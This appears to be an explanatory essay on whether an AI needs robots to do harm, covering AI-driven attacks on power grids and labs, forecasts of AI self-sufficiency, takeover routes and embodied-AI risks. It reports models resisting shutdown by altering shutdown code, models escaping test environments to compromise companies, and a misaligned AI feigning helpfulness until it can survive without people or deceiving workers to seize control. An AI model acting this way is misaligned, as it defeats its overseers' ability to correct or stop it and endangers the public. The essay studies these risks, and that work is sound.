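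Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the task easier than a real attack: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards matter for judging what a member of the public could do with the model, but they are less reassuring about an AI that acts on its own aims or a person who has a copy without safeguards. The lack of a security team matters more, because an alert team would have a good chance of noticing an intruder within 15 hours, although a small utility may have nobody watching overnight. The setup error makes the times and costs a poor guide to a real break-in.

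The target was also an office-type network, which the abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls an "enterprise network". The equivalent at the water works would be getting into the computers that hold the invoices. That might be enough for a shutdown like Colonial's, but not for an attack like Stuxnet.

Another of the institute's ranges, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it at first, though the AI Security Institute warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems. A newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, making it the first model to complete the range, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3.

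An AI with a 30% chance of success per attempt would probably fail to break into one particular plant on one particular day, but it would be likely to succeed at least once if it could try many plants. Ten independent attempts would give it a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^10). Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a failed one can alert other operators, and real plants differ from the simulation and from one another.

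Other researchers have built tests for specific parts of the plant. *CritBench* (2026) evaluates language models' hacking skills in digital substations, the points on a grid where equipment changes the voltage and switches lines on and off. *PLCBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents that already have access to a PLC can use that access to cause sustained physical impact. The duration matters because stopping a pump for two minutes, until an operator restarts it, does little harm.

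An article in the electricity industry magazine POWER, *minutes to exploit months to recover*, describes separate incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of test environments and compromised several real companies, apparently with no human direction and as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. These incidents match the worry about AI acting by itself more closely than any test with an assigned target does.

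Criminals are using AI agents too. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agents work faster, more cheaply and more persistently than people, but the NCSC says that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. In the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency's head forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Old, neglected weaknesses are common in industrial plants, so an AI would not need to find new ones to get into many plants.

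### Laboratories that work by remote control

An automated laboratory has machines that follow a written program to measure out liquids, heat and shake samples, and record the results. Some companies rent out theirs over the internet as *cloud laboratories*. A customer sends instructions for an experiment and receives the data. An AI can write those instructions as well as a person can, and it could use the laboratory as a paying customer without hacking anything.

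In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment in a system called Coscientist. The system looked up, planned and ran two well-known chemical reactions, although people carried the sample plates between machines. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project in February 2026. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to plan each new round. People still handled the chemicals that went into the machines.

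This kind of laboratory could remove an obstacle that Hong and colleagues found in their trial, where chatting with an AI did little to give novices the practical skill that laboratory work takes. A liquid-handling machine can already do the steps it was designed for. For the remaining steps, the AI would depend on the laboratory's trained staff, who carry out customers' orders.

The staff can also read those orders. A cloud laboratory knows who is paying, records every step and can refuse work. Many, but not all, companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of dangerous sequences, and in many countries the checks are voluntary. The AI would have to deceive these people and systems, much as it would the helpers in a chain of errands. Coscientist and the Ginkgo project both did harmless work with the laboratory's full cooperation, so neither tested whether a dangerous order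 would get through.

If one did get through, it could cause a different kind of harm from a power station or a pipeline, because a contagious virus makes more of itself and nobody can call it back. A valve in the wrong position affects whatever is downstream of it, and a repair crew can close it.

### How much harm, and for how long

Lee found the three historical cases reassuring. He writes that even if AI made such attacks 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging, they would be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat".

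A rough calculation supports him. Suppose all three had been as bad as the Ukrainian blackout, with 200,000 people losing power for six hours. That makes 3.6 million person-hours without electricity over 15 years, or 240,000 a year. A thousandfold increase would bring this to 240 million a year, or about 42 minutes for each of the 340 million people in the United States. Americans already lose power for several hours in a typical year, largely because of storms.

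The average does not show how concentrated the harm could be. Two million people losing power for five days would also add up to 240 million person-hours. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off more than 4.5 million homes in Texas, some of them for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, mostly from cold. Recovery would also be slower if many places failed at once. Ukraine's electricity companies could send crews to the affected substations because only part of the country had lost power. An AI that could run many copies of itself might attack hundreds of substations on the same night, and there would not be enough crews for all of them. Lee's multiplication does not account for this because it treats the attacks as separate events.

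Recovery also depends on whether the attack damages the machinery. If it doesn't, service can return in hours or days, even if the computers take far longer to clean. According to POWER's article, infrastructure companies need months to discover a cyber incident and recover from it. In Ukraine, power returned the same night, but the control centres were still not fully working two months later.

Broken machinery is a more serious problem. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands to its circuit breakers. A country can replace one generator fairly easily, but large transformers are harder to replace because manufacturers build many of them to order, and buyers have recently waited two years or more. An attack that destroyed dozens of transformers could leave a region short of electricity for much longer than any past attack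 has. Nobody has carried out such an attack, and an AI attempting one would have to get past the protective equipment at many sites.

A chemical plant can kill people directly. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands within days. The leak was not a cyberattack, and modern plants have safeguards that Bhopal lacked or had switched off, but it gives an idea of the worst a single site can do.

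An AI without robots could realistically cause local harm through fixed machinery, though most of the damage hackers have done this way was reversible within days or months. Mass catastrophe is possible through a long, widespread blackout or a laboratory-made disease. The evidence for either is much weaker, because no test has shown an AI carrying out every step from the first break-in to lasting physical damage at many sites.

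Taking over a country is harder still, because switching off the grid would not give an AI control of it. The data centres that run the AI would also lose power once their backup generators ran out of fuel. The AI would do better to keep the grid running and threaten to switch it off. But the workers in Ukraine regained control of the grid by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. To keep control of a grid, an AI would have to keep such workers away from the equipment, yet it would need them whenever something broke.

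## Whether an AI could do without human workers

Ukraine's repair crews are part of a much larger workforce that every AI system depends on. People mine the fuel, build the transformers, lay the cables and replace failed servers. This dependence supports a stronger version of the claim that AI needs robots, which is that an AI might do terrible damage through people or networked machines, but without robots it could not keep running after its victims were gone.

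### The dependence argument

Lee argues that an AI would still need people after releasing a virus because modern services require so much repair work. Large staffs constantly repair the electricity and phone systems that look automatic to customers, he writes in Understanding AI. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any AI connected to it. In 2023, Lee knew of few if any robots that could repair an overhead power line, drive a delivery truck or replace a failing server. Robots also break down, and people repair them, so a fleet without human maintenance would shrink until no working robots were left.

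Lee thinks human power comes more from specialised workers and their tools than from individual intelligence. He imagines sending a modern weapons expert back 100,000 years to live near a Neanderthal tribe. The expert knows how a gun works but doesn't have the time or resources to make one before he starves or the Neanderthals kill him. Lee concludes that an AI could take over only gradually, over several decades, as robots came to do a large share of physical work.

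The risk researcher Alexey Turchin accepts much of this in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, but he writes that an AI without robots could still kill everyone and itself, or rule the world by enslaving people. In his view, it would need robots only to rule a world without people.

Turchin's preferred candidate for that machinery is nanotechnology, meaning microscopic robots that copy themselves. An AI could make them quickly and out of sight, and they would not depend on a few data centres that an air strike could destroy. Many people doubt that such machines are possible, so Turchin also describes a route that needs neither nanotechnology nor an AI vastly smarter than people. The AI gains control of one country with human help, perhaps as the secret adviser to its leader. Robots there build more robots, underground where possible,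 until the robot economy is about as large as the whole world's. The AI attacks everyone else only after that, using biological and nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

Turchin thinks the building stage might take around a year, and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. He concedes that the AI could hardly hide so large an economy, and that the country would be most exposed to attack during construction. Lee and Turchin agree that an AI needs robots to live without people, but disagree about how long it would take to get them.

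### Self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 newsletter post, Cotra proposes calling AI self-sufficient if the AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

Even staying switched on would be demanding, because the AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply, the buildings and the chips. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that they would need more hardware, which means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building new data centres and power stations.

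A simple model shows the difference between a large fleet of robots and a self-sustaining one. Suppose that the work of each robot yields *b* new robots a year and that a fraction *d* of the fleet wears out each year. The fleet then grows at a rate of *b* − *d*, and it doubles every

0.69 / (b − d) years

If a fleet of robots builds 0.9 new robots a year for each existing one and loses 0.2, it doubles in about a year. If it loses robots faster than it builds them, it shrinks, however many there were at the start. Chips, transformers and mining equipment would also have to be replaced at least as fast as they wear out.

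Cotra's definition depends on both what AI can do and what companies have installed. An AI might know how to run a power station while people still do all the work there. If those people died, the AI might not get robots into place before the power failed. Cotra argues that once AI can handle every step of its own production, AI companies and chip makers will race to use it, and practical obstacles will delay them by a couple of years at most.

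A later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, sets out three further stages for any sector of the economy. A sector reaches *adequacy* when its machines can produce at least something without people. Farming has not reached this stage. Tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously, but output would fall to zero if nobody could do farm work. At *parity*, losing the AIs would slow the work more than losing all the people would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner makes the computer play worse.

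Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Self-sufficiency is close to adequacy in AI production but slightly stricter, because the machines must produce more than wears out. Supremacy in production comes much later. By then, Cotra writes, AIs and robots would be better than people at practically any physical task with a measurable result, every country would rely on an automated military, and the AIs could trivially take over if they wanted to.

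A barely self-sufficient AI could outlive humanity if a disease killed everyone, but it might lose a war against living people who had most of the world's factories. Self-sufficiency therefore removes one obstacle to a takeover but doesn't guarantee that an attempt would succeed.

### Why forecasts differ by decades

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI could do without human workers. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January post she allows that it might come within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

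Lee is cautious because he has seen working robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. It seemed that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but they still are not, and Lee suspects the reasons are reliability, repair work and thin profit margins. He expects a similar delay with humanoids. After someone builds a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

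Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use because of poor software rather than poor bodies. If she is right, better software could make thousands of existing robots useful at once, and existing humanoid factories could supply more. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, above all the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it.

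Good evidence supports Cotra's view of control. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on XDOF's tasks was about double its predecessor's, and the improvement came from a new model rather than a new hand. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Simple hands can do skilled work if whoever controls them is competent. Lee partly concedes this, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

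Lee's point about repair is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heals minor injuries, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. A fleet of 100 million such robots would need 100 million repairs a week, and the robots doing the repairs would be breaking down at the same rate. Laboratory tests don't measure durability. Having a robot fold a shirt thirty times can show whether it is able to do the task, but the test is too short to show whether its elbow will last a year.

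Cotra and Lee also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover what it needed through experiment. Lee doubts that replacing the remaining workers would be so profitable, since machines probably do most of the routine work in these factories already.

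How much the loss of the workers' knowledge would matter depends on how they leave. If they all died tomorrow, their knowledge would be lost, which is a strong reason for an AI not to strike early. If companies replaced them over ten years, the workers would spend those years correcting the systems that were taking over their jobs, and much of what they knew would pass to the AI.

The argument about dates rests on another about how many people an AI would still need. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She can imagine that number falling to thousands, with millions of robots doing the rest of the work. Lee does not find this plausible, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a machine does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the last 1%. He expects many industries to settle on specialised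 machines with human helpers, because these are often cheaper than humanoid robots.

Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong. Shipments have risen steeply in 2026, but most of the machines went to entertainment, research and similar uses. It would be stronger evidence against his forecast if companies were buying humanoids to replace mechanics.

An AI might not need conventional robots to replace human workers. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she would not call this very unlikely. Lee doesn't rule it out either, but he suspects it would take decades. He says nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch, even though aircraft outperform birds in some respects.

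### How fast robots could multiply

If a robot population doubles every *T* years, the time it takes to grow from *N₀* to *N* is

t = T × log₂(N / N₀)

Growing from 50,000 general-purpose robots to 100 million is a 2,000-fold increase, or about 11 doublings. That takes 11 years if the number doubles every year, five and a half years if it doubles every six months, and under three years if it doubles every three months. The target matters much less than the doubling time, because reaching a billion robots takes only 3.3 more doublings.

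The world has roughly 50,000 humanoid robots, but they are not yet general-purpose in the sense the example requires. When Cotra and Lee discuss bodies and brains, they disagree about whether the count has started.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. They are wary of this trend because it began from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the machines for research or marketing. Production of robot arms, a mature industry, doubled only every eight years. Bank of America forecasts that humanoid shipments will rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030 (Fortune, 2026), which is a doubling about every 13 months. The forecast's starting figure may prove too high, because by Counterpoint Research's count, makers would have to ship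 over 50,000 humanoids in the last quarter of 2026 to reach it, about three times as many as in the quarter before.

These trends might be a poor guide to a world in which robots could do most manual work, because demand for robots would then be enormous. Denain and Rivière suppose that robots gain this ability at the end of 2027. They looked at earlier surges in demand, such as those for American tanks in the Second World War and drones during the war in Ukraine, and found that annual growth multipliers rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. They then worked out what would limit robot production.

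The initial delay comes from building new factories. A Chinese company in a hurry can build one in six to nine months. A Western company usually needs two years or more, though it might convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would be needed to build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

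The scarcest parts are precision *reducers*, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The low-to-medium-range humanoid that Denain and Rivière analysed needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none go to other uses. More dexterous hands would need more gears. But the gears don't require the extreme precision of computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly.

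Given these limits, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

Their figures can be extended past 2030. If production stood at 2 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, the total number of humanoids would pass 100 million early in 2036 if none wore out, just as Cotra's ten years end. If production stood at 10 million a year instead, the total would pass 100 million around the end of 2033. Both dates assume robots that can do most manual work by the end of 2027, so Cotra's forecast has little room for delay if self-sufficiency needs 100 million humanoids. It has more room if a few million would be enough, or if simpler machines could do many of the jobs.

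Lee's forecast also has a weak point. If capable robots did not arrive until the end of 2035 and production then followed the slower path, the number of robots would still pass 100 million in early 2044. That is within the 20-year period to which Lee gives less than a 10% chance, so manufacturing speed alone can't justify so low a figure. The forecast depends on robots remaining unreliable or hard to repair well into the 2030s, or on something other than robots, such as chip factories, holding the AIs back.

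Some estimates are much higher. *Once robots can do physical jobs* suggests that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. Reaching that rate from 10,000 a year would take nearly 17 doublings, or one about every three and a half months. The amount of material is plausible, since the roughly 90 million cars that factories make each year weigh about as much as 2 billion humanoids. But a billion humanoids of the type Denain and Rivière analysed would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current production.

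Cost is less likely to be the obstacle. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the price of a humanoid robot at about $100,000 and uses solar panels as a guide to how it might fall. Solar panels became 20% cheaper with each doubling of production. At that rate, ten doublings would bring the price of a humanoid down to about $11,000.

### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out the effect of robots building more robots. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, tries to estimate that effect. He uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. The tables might show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Binder combines them with tables of the equipment each industry owns to calculate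 how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including making more machines.

An economy with a single product shows the idea. Let *a* be the share of output that production uses up, including wear, *k* the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, and *s* the share of the surplus that goes into expansion. The economy grows at a yearly rate of

s(1 − a) / k

If *a* is 0.5, *k* is 0.7 and the whole surplus goes into expansion, growth is about 0.71 a year and output doubles in roughly a year. If only 4% of the surplus goes into expansion, doubling takes 24 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Binder expects such a large change. People now consume most of what they produce, and extra factories would be little use without workers to staff them. If factories could make the workers as well, far more of the output could go into expansion.

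Using the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated American economy could double its output about once a year. With construction time included, output would still double in well under two years. If half the output went to people, the economy would double every 20 months. Metals would last a long time, but oil would run short, and an economy that used solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels would double closer to every two years.

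Growth would start more slowly than this, because the automated factories don't exist yet. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. He also assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, which he says current systems are not close to doing.

Even if Binder is right about growth, an economy could grow explosively while its AIs still depended on people for their survival. He argues that a few tasks that resist automation would hardly slow the economy. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other tasks could move over to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But an AI that had killed those workers would have nobody to do the remaining task. If that task were essential, such as repairing a machine that makes chips, production would eventually stop.

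Binder's figures also make Turchin's one-year estimate look much too short. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, so an AI that controlled it would need two doublings to build an economy the size of the world's. North Korea, which Turchin mentions as a place where a secret adviser might succeed, produces perhaps 1/4,000 of world output and would need about 12. At one doubling a year, this would take two years for the United States and about 12 for North Korea, starting only once automation was complete. Foreign governments would have that time to notice the imports, the power stations and the excavated rock.

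### Control of automated factories

An AI would not have to build this machinery in secret if companies built it for profit. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) writes that, other things equal, a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) seeking power over people could control automated factories, laboratories, vehicles and power grids much more easily than ones that need human labour. He singles out general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing because whoever controls them can use them to build a wide range of things.

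If an AI manager told a thousand workers in a car factory to start making weapons parts, some would ask why, some would refuse, and one would probably tell a newspaper. The AI would have to deceive, pay or threaten them. Robots on the same line would follow the new program. The AI would still need access to change that program, and a human supervisor might notice the change. But a company that had put the AI in charge of the line would already have given it that access and would have few supervisors left.

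An AI's dependence on people is therefore not a permanent safeguard. Every company that automates a mine or a power station for ordinary commercial reasons removes some of the workers who could have refused an AI's orders. Lee expects this to happen slowly enough for people to change course, but they would need to notice that something was wrong. An AI that understood its dependence would have a reason to be helpful until it no longer needed people, so its good behaviour before then would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The date is speculative, but the order of events follows from Lee's argument.

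### Whether an AI would avoid a strike it could not survive

The dependence argument assumes that an AI would hold back from an attack that would also destroy it. People usually hold back in this situation because evolution gave them a strong fear of death. An AI would want to survive only if its training produced that desire or if it needed to survive to achieve something else.

A system that cared about one result, and not about existing afterwards, would have no such reason to hold back. In the *AI 2027* scenario, individual copies of the fictional model Agent-4 do not mind being shut down, because this happens routinely in research, while the collective of copies tries to preserve itself. This is speculation, but it shows that an AI's concern for survival could depend on whether one copy or the whole group is deciding. Lee's argument would apply more to the collective than to a single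 copy with a dangerous task.

An AI that did want to survive could also miscalculate by attacking before it was self-sufficient, expecting to finish the necessary machinery before its computers failed. Owners commonly replace servers after five or six years. Going from 50,000 robots to 5 million would take more than six and a half years if the number doubled every year, but only about 20 months if it doubled every three months. An AI that expected its robots to multiply much faster than they did would destroy itself as well as its victims. Overlooking a single chip factory setting that nobody had written down could also be fatal.

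When a person misuses an AI, the AI's interests may not matter. In discussing other dangers, Understanding AI argues that an AI built by terrorists may behave badly because it shares their goals. Lee's argument does not apply to people who do not care what happens to the data centres, and they could use an AI to cause a mass catastrophe even if no AI held power afterwards.

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace people, although he hopes people would not put up with it.

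Whether the workers would have a choice depends partly on how many of them the AI needed. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be hard to monitor, and a strike by a fraction of them could cut off the AI's electricity. Governments have long had a similar problem. Binder argues that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has supported political accountability, and that rulers with enough oil money can often ignore their people. An AI with enough robots would be in the same position.

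Tens of millions is also less than 1% of the world's population. An AI that depended on 50 million people would have reason to keep them alive, along with the people who grow their food and treat their illnesses, but not necessarily anyone else. A contagious virus would be a poor weapon for such an AI because it could kill the workers too. The AI could still let other people go without power or food, provided the workers did not revolt.

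Cotra says a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough if the number of workers needed fell to thousands or hundreds. She does not know how many are needed today, and proposes that researchers map the whole chain of AI production, from mines to data centres, and record how many people each step still requires. An AI attempting a takeover in the near future would probably try to reduce its dependence on people first, and she suggests watching for signs of that.

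## What a robot body adds to the harm an AI can do

An AI would probably need millions of robots to outlast its human workers. Companies are putting AI models into robots for more ordinary reasons, a few machines at a time, and the same models often run on servers too. The warehouse company described earlier could use one copy of its language model to drive the one-armed robot and another to answer customers' emails. Both copies have the same knowledge and faults, so any difference in the harm they can do comes from the body.

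### Embodiment gain

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term *embodiment gain* for the improvement in an AI model's capabilities from connecting it to physical actuators and sensors. This is one of several "non-model gains", which require no advance in the underlying model. Others include giving the model more computing time for each question, connecting it to better tools, or supplying something its developer never had, such as classified data or military hardware.

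AI developers mostly look for dangerous capabilities before they release a model, and they choose safeguards based on what they find. Goemans and colleagues argue that this works less well as more of a system's ability comes from what other people add after release. For example, experimenters connected GPT-6 Astra to robots soon after it came out. A body also allows a model's errors to cause physical harm. A false statement about what is in a bottle is a nuisance in an email, but a robot might act on it and pour the contents into a hot pan.

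Goemans and colleagues treat embodiment as a problem for the coming years and do not measure how much a robot body adds to the harm an AI can do. An AI also loses something when it depends on a machine that can run out of power or fall over.

### Four kinds of risk

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups and compare each with the risks of AI that has no body.

| Risk | AI without a body | What a body adds |
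|---|---|---|
| Physical: deliberate and accidental harm | Harms people only indirectly | Can hit, cut or run into people |
| Informational: loss of privacy, misinformation | Leaks personal data and invents facts | Carries cameras and microphones around, and may act on a mistake about an object in view |
| Economic: lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power | Replaces some mental work | Replaces physical work, including growing food and building shelter |
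| Social: bias, unclear liability, lack of trust, unhealthy attachment | Treats some users unfairly | Can turn bias into injury, for example if a peacekeeping robot misjudges a passer-by |

They accept that many of these risks extend those that AI without a body already poses. The informational risks can also add to physical danger, because a home robot's cameras could show a burglar when the house is empty.

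The taxonomy is useful for listing what could go wrong, but seeing where a body would hinder an AI trying to do harm requires going through the threat model.

### What the AI can reach

The copy that answers emails can reach anything on a network it has access to, and anyone who reads its messages. Without a person's help, it cannot turn a hand-operated valve, take a paper file from a drawer or use a computer with no network connection. The robot could do all three if its hands were good enough and the objects were in its building. At Natanz, a capable cleaning robot could have plugged in the portable drive that carried Stuxnet.

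A robot's sensors also let an AI observe more. Perlo and colleagues point out that AI without a body collects data through screens or from fixed points such as security cameras, while a robot carries its cameras and microphones from room to room. In a home, it could learn where people sleep, where they keep their medicines and which door does not lock. A government or company with access to that data could follow people's movements all day.

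A robot can act in only one place at a time. An AI on a server can try to break into waterworks in fifty cities on the same evening, but to do physical damage at fifty sites with robots, it would need a suitable robot at each one. A warehouse robot can't get to the next town, and a locked door or a flight of stairs may stop it before it leaves the building. Its battery also has to last for the whole job.

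### How quickly harm follows a decision

A robot arm can break someone's wrist less than a second after it receives a command, while harm through people or fixed machinery often takes hours or days. The water tank in the earlier example took ten hours to overflow, and a hired helper has to read the request and travel to the job.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI, explain that a robot's physical motion can amplify a failure before anything corrects it. The same image-recognition model can be harmless on a server and hazardous once it is connected to actuators. A simple case is a robot that takes a person for empty floor and discovers its mistake late. If it moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and brakes at rate *a*, the distance it covers before stopping is

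v × t + v² / (2a)

A robot that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 60 centimetres to stop when moving at 1 metre a second, and almost 10 metres at 7 metres a second.

Humanoid robots can already run at about 7 metres a second in favourable conditions. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes one that averaged that speed over a half-marathon in Beijing this year. It finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, whereas the winning robot in 2025 took more than two and a half hours. Sexton's remark that humanoids travel at no more than a couple of miles per hour is therefore out of date for the fastest of them. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, a robot running at 7 metres a second would hit a bystander with about 49 times as much energy as it would at 1 metre a second.

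A large language model is too slow to prevent such a collision. Astra can pause for seconds between movements, and in two seconds the runner would cover 14 metres. Protection has to come from faster software or hardware in the robot itself.

A robot can injure the person beside it before anyone reacts, but harm this fast is usually local. An epidemic would take weeks to spread but could kill millions.

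### Whether anyone can undo the harm

If the email copy deletes a customer's order, the company can restore it from a backup, but it can't undo a crushed hand. Barez similarly contrasts errors in text, such as a typo or an invented fact, with errors of physical judgement, which may be irreversible. Feng and colleagues make recovery a separate part of their definition of safety because making failures rarer does not help with the ones that still happen.

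Harm done by a robot is not always harder to reverse than harm done by software alone. Nobody can make a leaked secret private again, and a persuasive chatbot could talk someone into an irreversible act. Many of a robot's mistakes, such as leaving a crate in the wrong bay, take a minute to fix.

Developers can also learn less about a robot than about a software agent before they release it. A software agent can fail thousands of times in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and its developer can reset everything after each failure. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post announcing a robot safety research laboratory, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that sandboxing and rollback are much harder with robots. Real-world tests are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically put a child in a kitchen with a robot that might scald her. Simulations avoid that problem, but a capable model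 might recognise that a kitchen is simulated and behave better than it would in a real one.

A robot can also cause harm long after it stops moving. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The robot hits no one, and they write that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact.

### Who would notice

A robot is easy to see, which is one of its main weaknesses as a tool for deliberate harm. Most people who saw a humanoid carrying a can of petrol across a car park would wonder why, whereas finding an intruder in a computer network takes special software and someone who knows what to look for.

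This protection weakens as robots become familiar. Hospital staff who see the same delivery robot fifty times a day will stop watching it, and a robot in a home may have no witnesses. A harmful act can also look like ordinary work, as when a robot closes the wrong valve.

Automated monitoring may be harder with a robot than with a chatbot. A language model's output is text, which a person or another AI can read. A vision-language-action model outputs gripper positions as a list of numbers, and a monitor can't tell from those numbers whether the gripper is about to put a cup on a table or on someone's fingers. Alt and colleagues note that most current methods for testing and controlling AI depend on language. If the robot gets 50 commands a second, the monitor would also have only 20 milliseconds to judge each one.

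### How people could switch it off

A worker who distrusts the warehouse robot can press its stop button, wait for its battery to run down or, if it is light enough, push it over. The robot's joints also wear out, and it depends on people for repairs. Even the record-breaking runner in Beijing had a track mapped in advance, a lane to itself and a human support crew following it. The copy on the server also depends on people, but they work in a data centre and may not know what it is doing. If someone steals that copy, or it copies itself elsewhere, finding every computer that runs it could be very difficult.

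A large fleet is harder to stop than one robot. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down or changing a fleet could mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Its owner could avoid this by keeping every robot permanently online, but that gives hackers a way in and raises privacy concerns. If the robots rely on an AI model in a data centre, stopping that service leaves them without instructions, but robots that carry their own model could keep operating after losing the connection.

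Robots with capable hands might also interfere with their own safety equipment. Alt and colleagues suggest that a robot could remove a guardrail by physically changing its own hardware, which a program on a server cannot do by itself.

### Why AI models sometimes resist shutdown

A stop command that goes through the AI model works only if the model complies. Palisade Research's *Technical Report* of February 2026 describes trials in which a language model controlled a robot dog. After it saw a person press the shutdown button, the model acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

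With only ten physical trials, the true rate of resistance could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. The model's methods included changing the shutdown code, which an AI without a body could also do. The result is therefore poor evidence that a body makes a model more likely to resist, but resistance matters more when it keeps a machine moving.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier Palisade test that involved no robot. The model had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through it was told that asking for the next one would shut it down. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 7% of runs. When the initial instructions said it must allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, compliance reached 100% in 1,000 runs.

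Compliance stayed at 100% when the researchers told the model that a newer one would replace it and that its files would be wiped. It was also 100% under the original instructions if the shutdown came after the model had finished the maths. A model that valued its own survival would have had a reason to resist in both cases. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority, but did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

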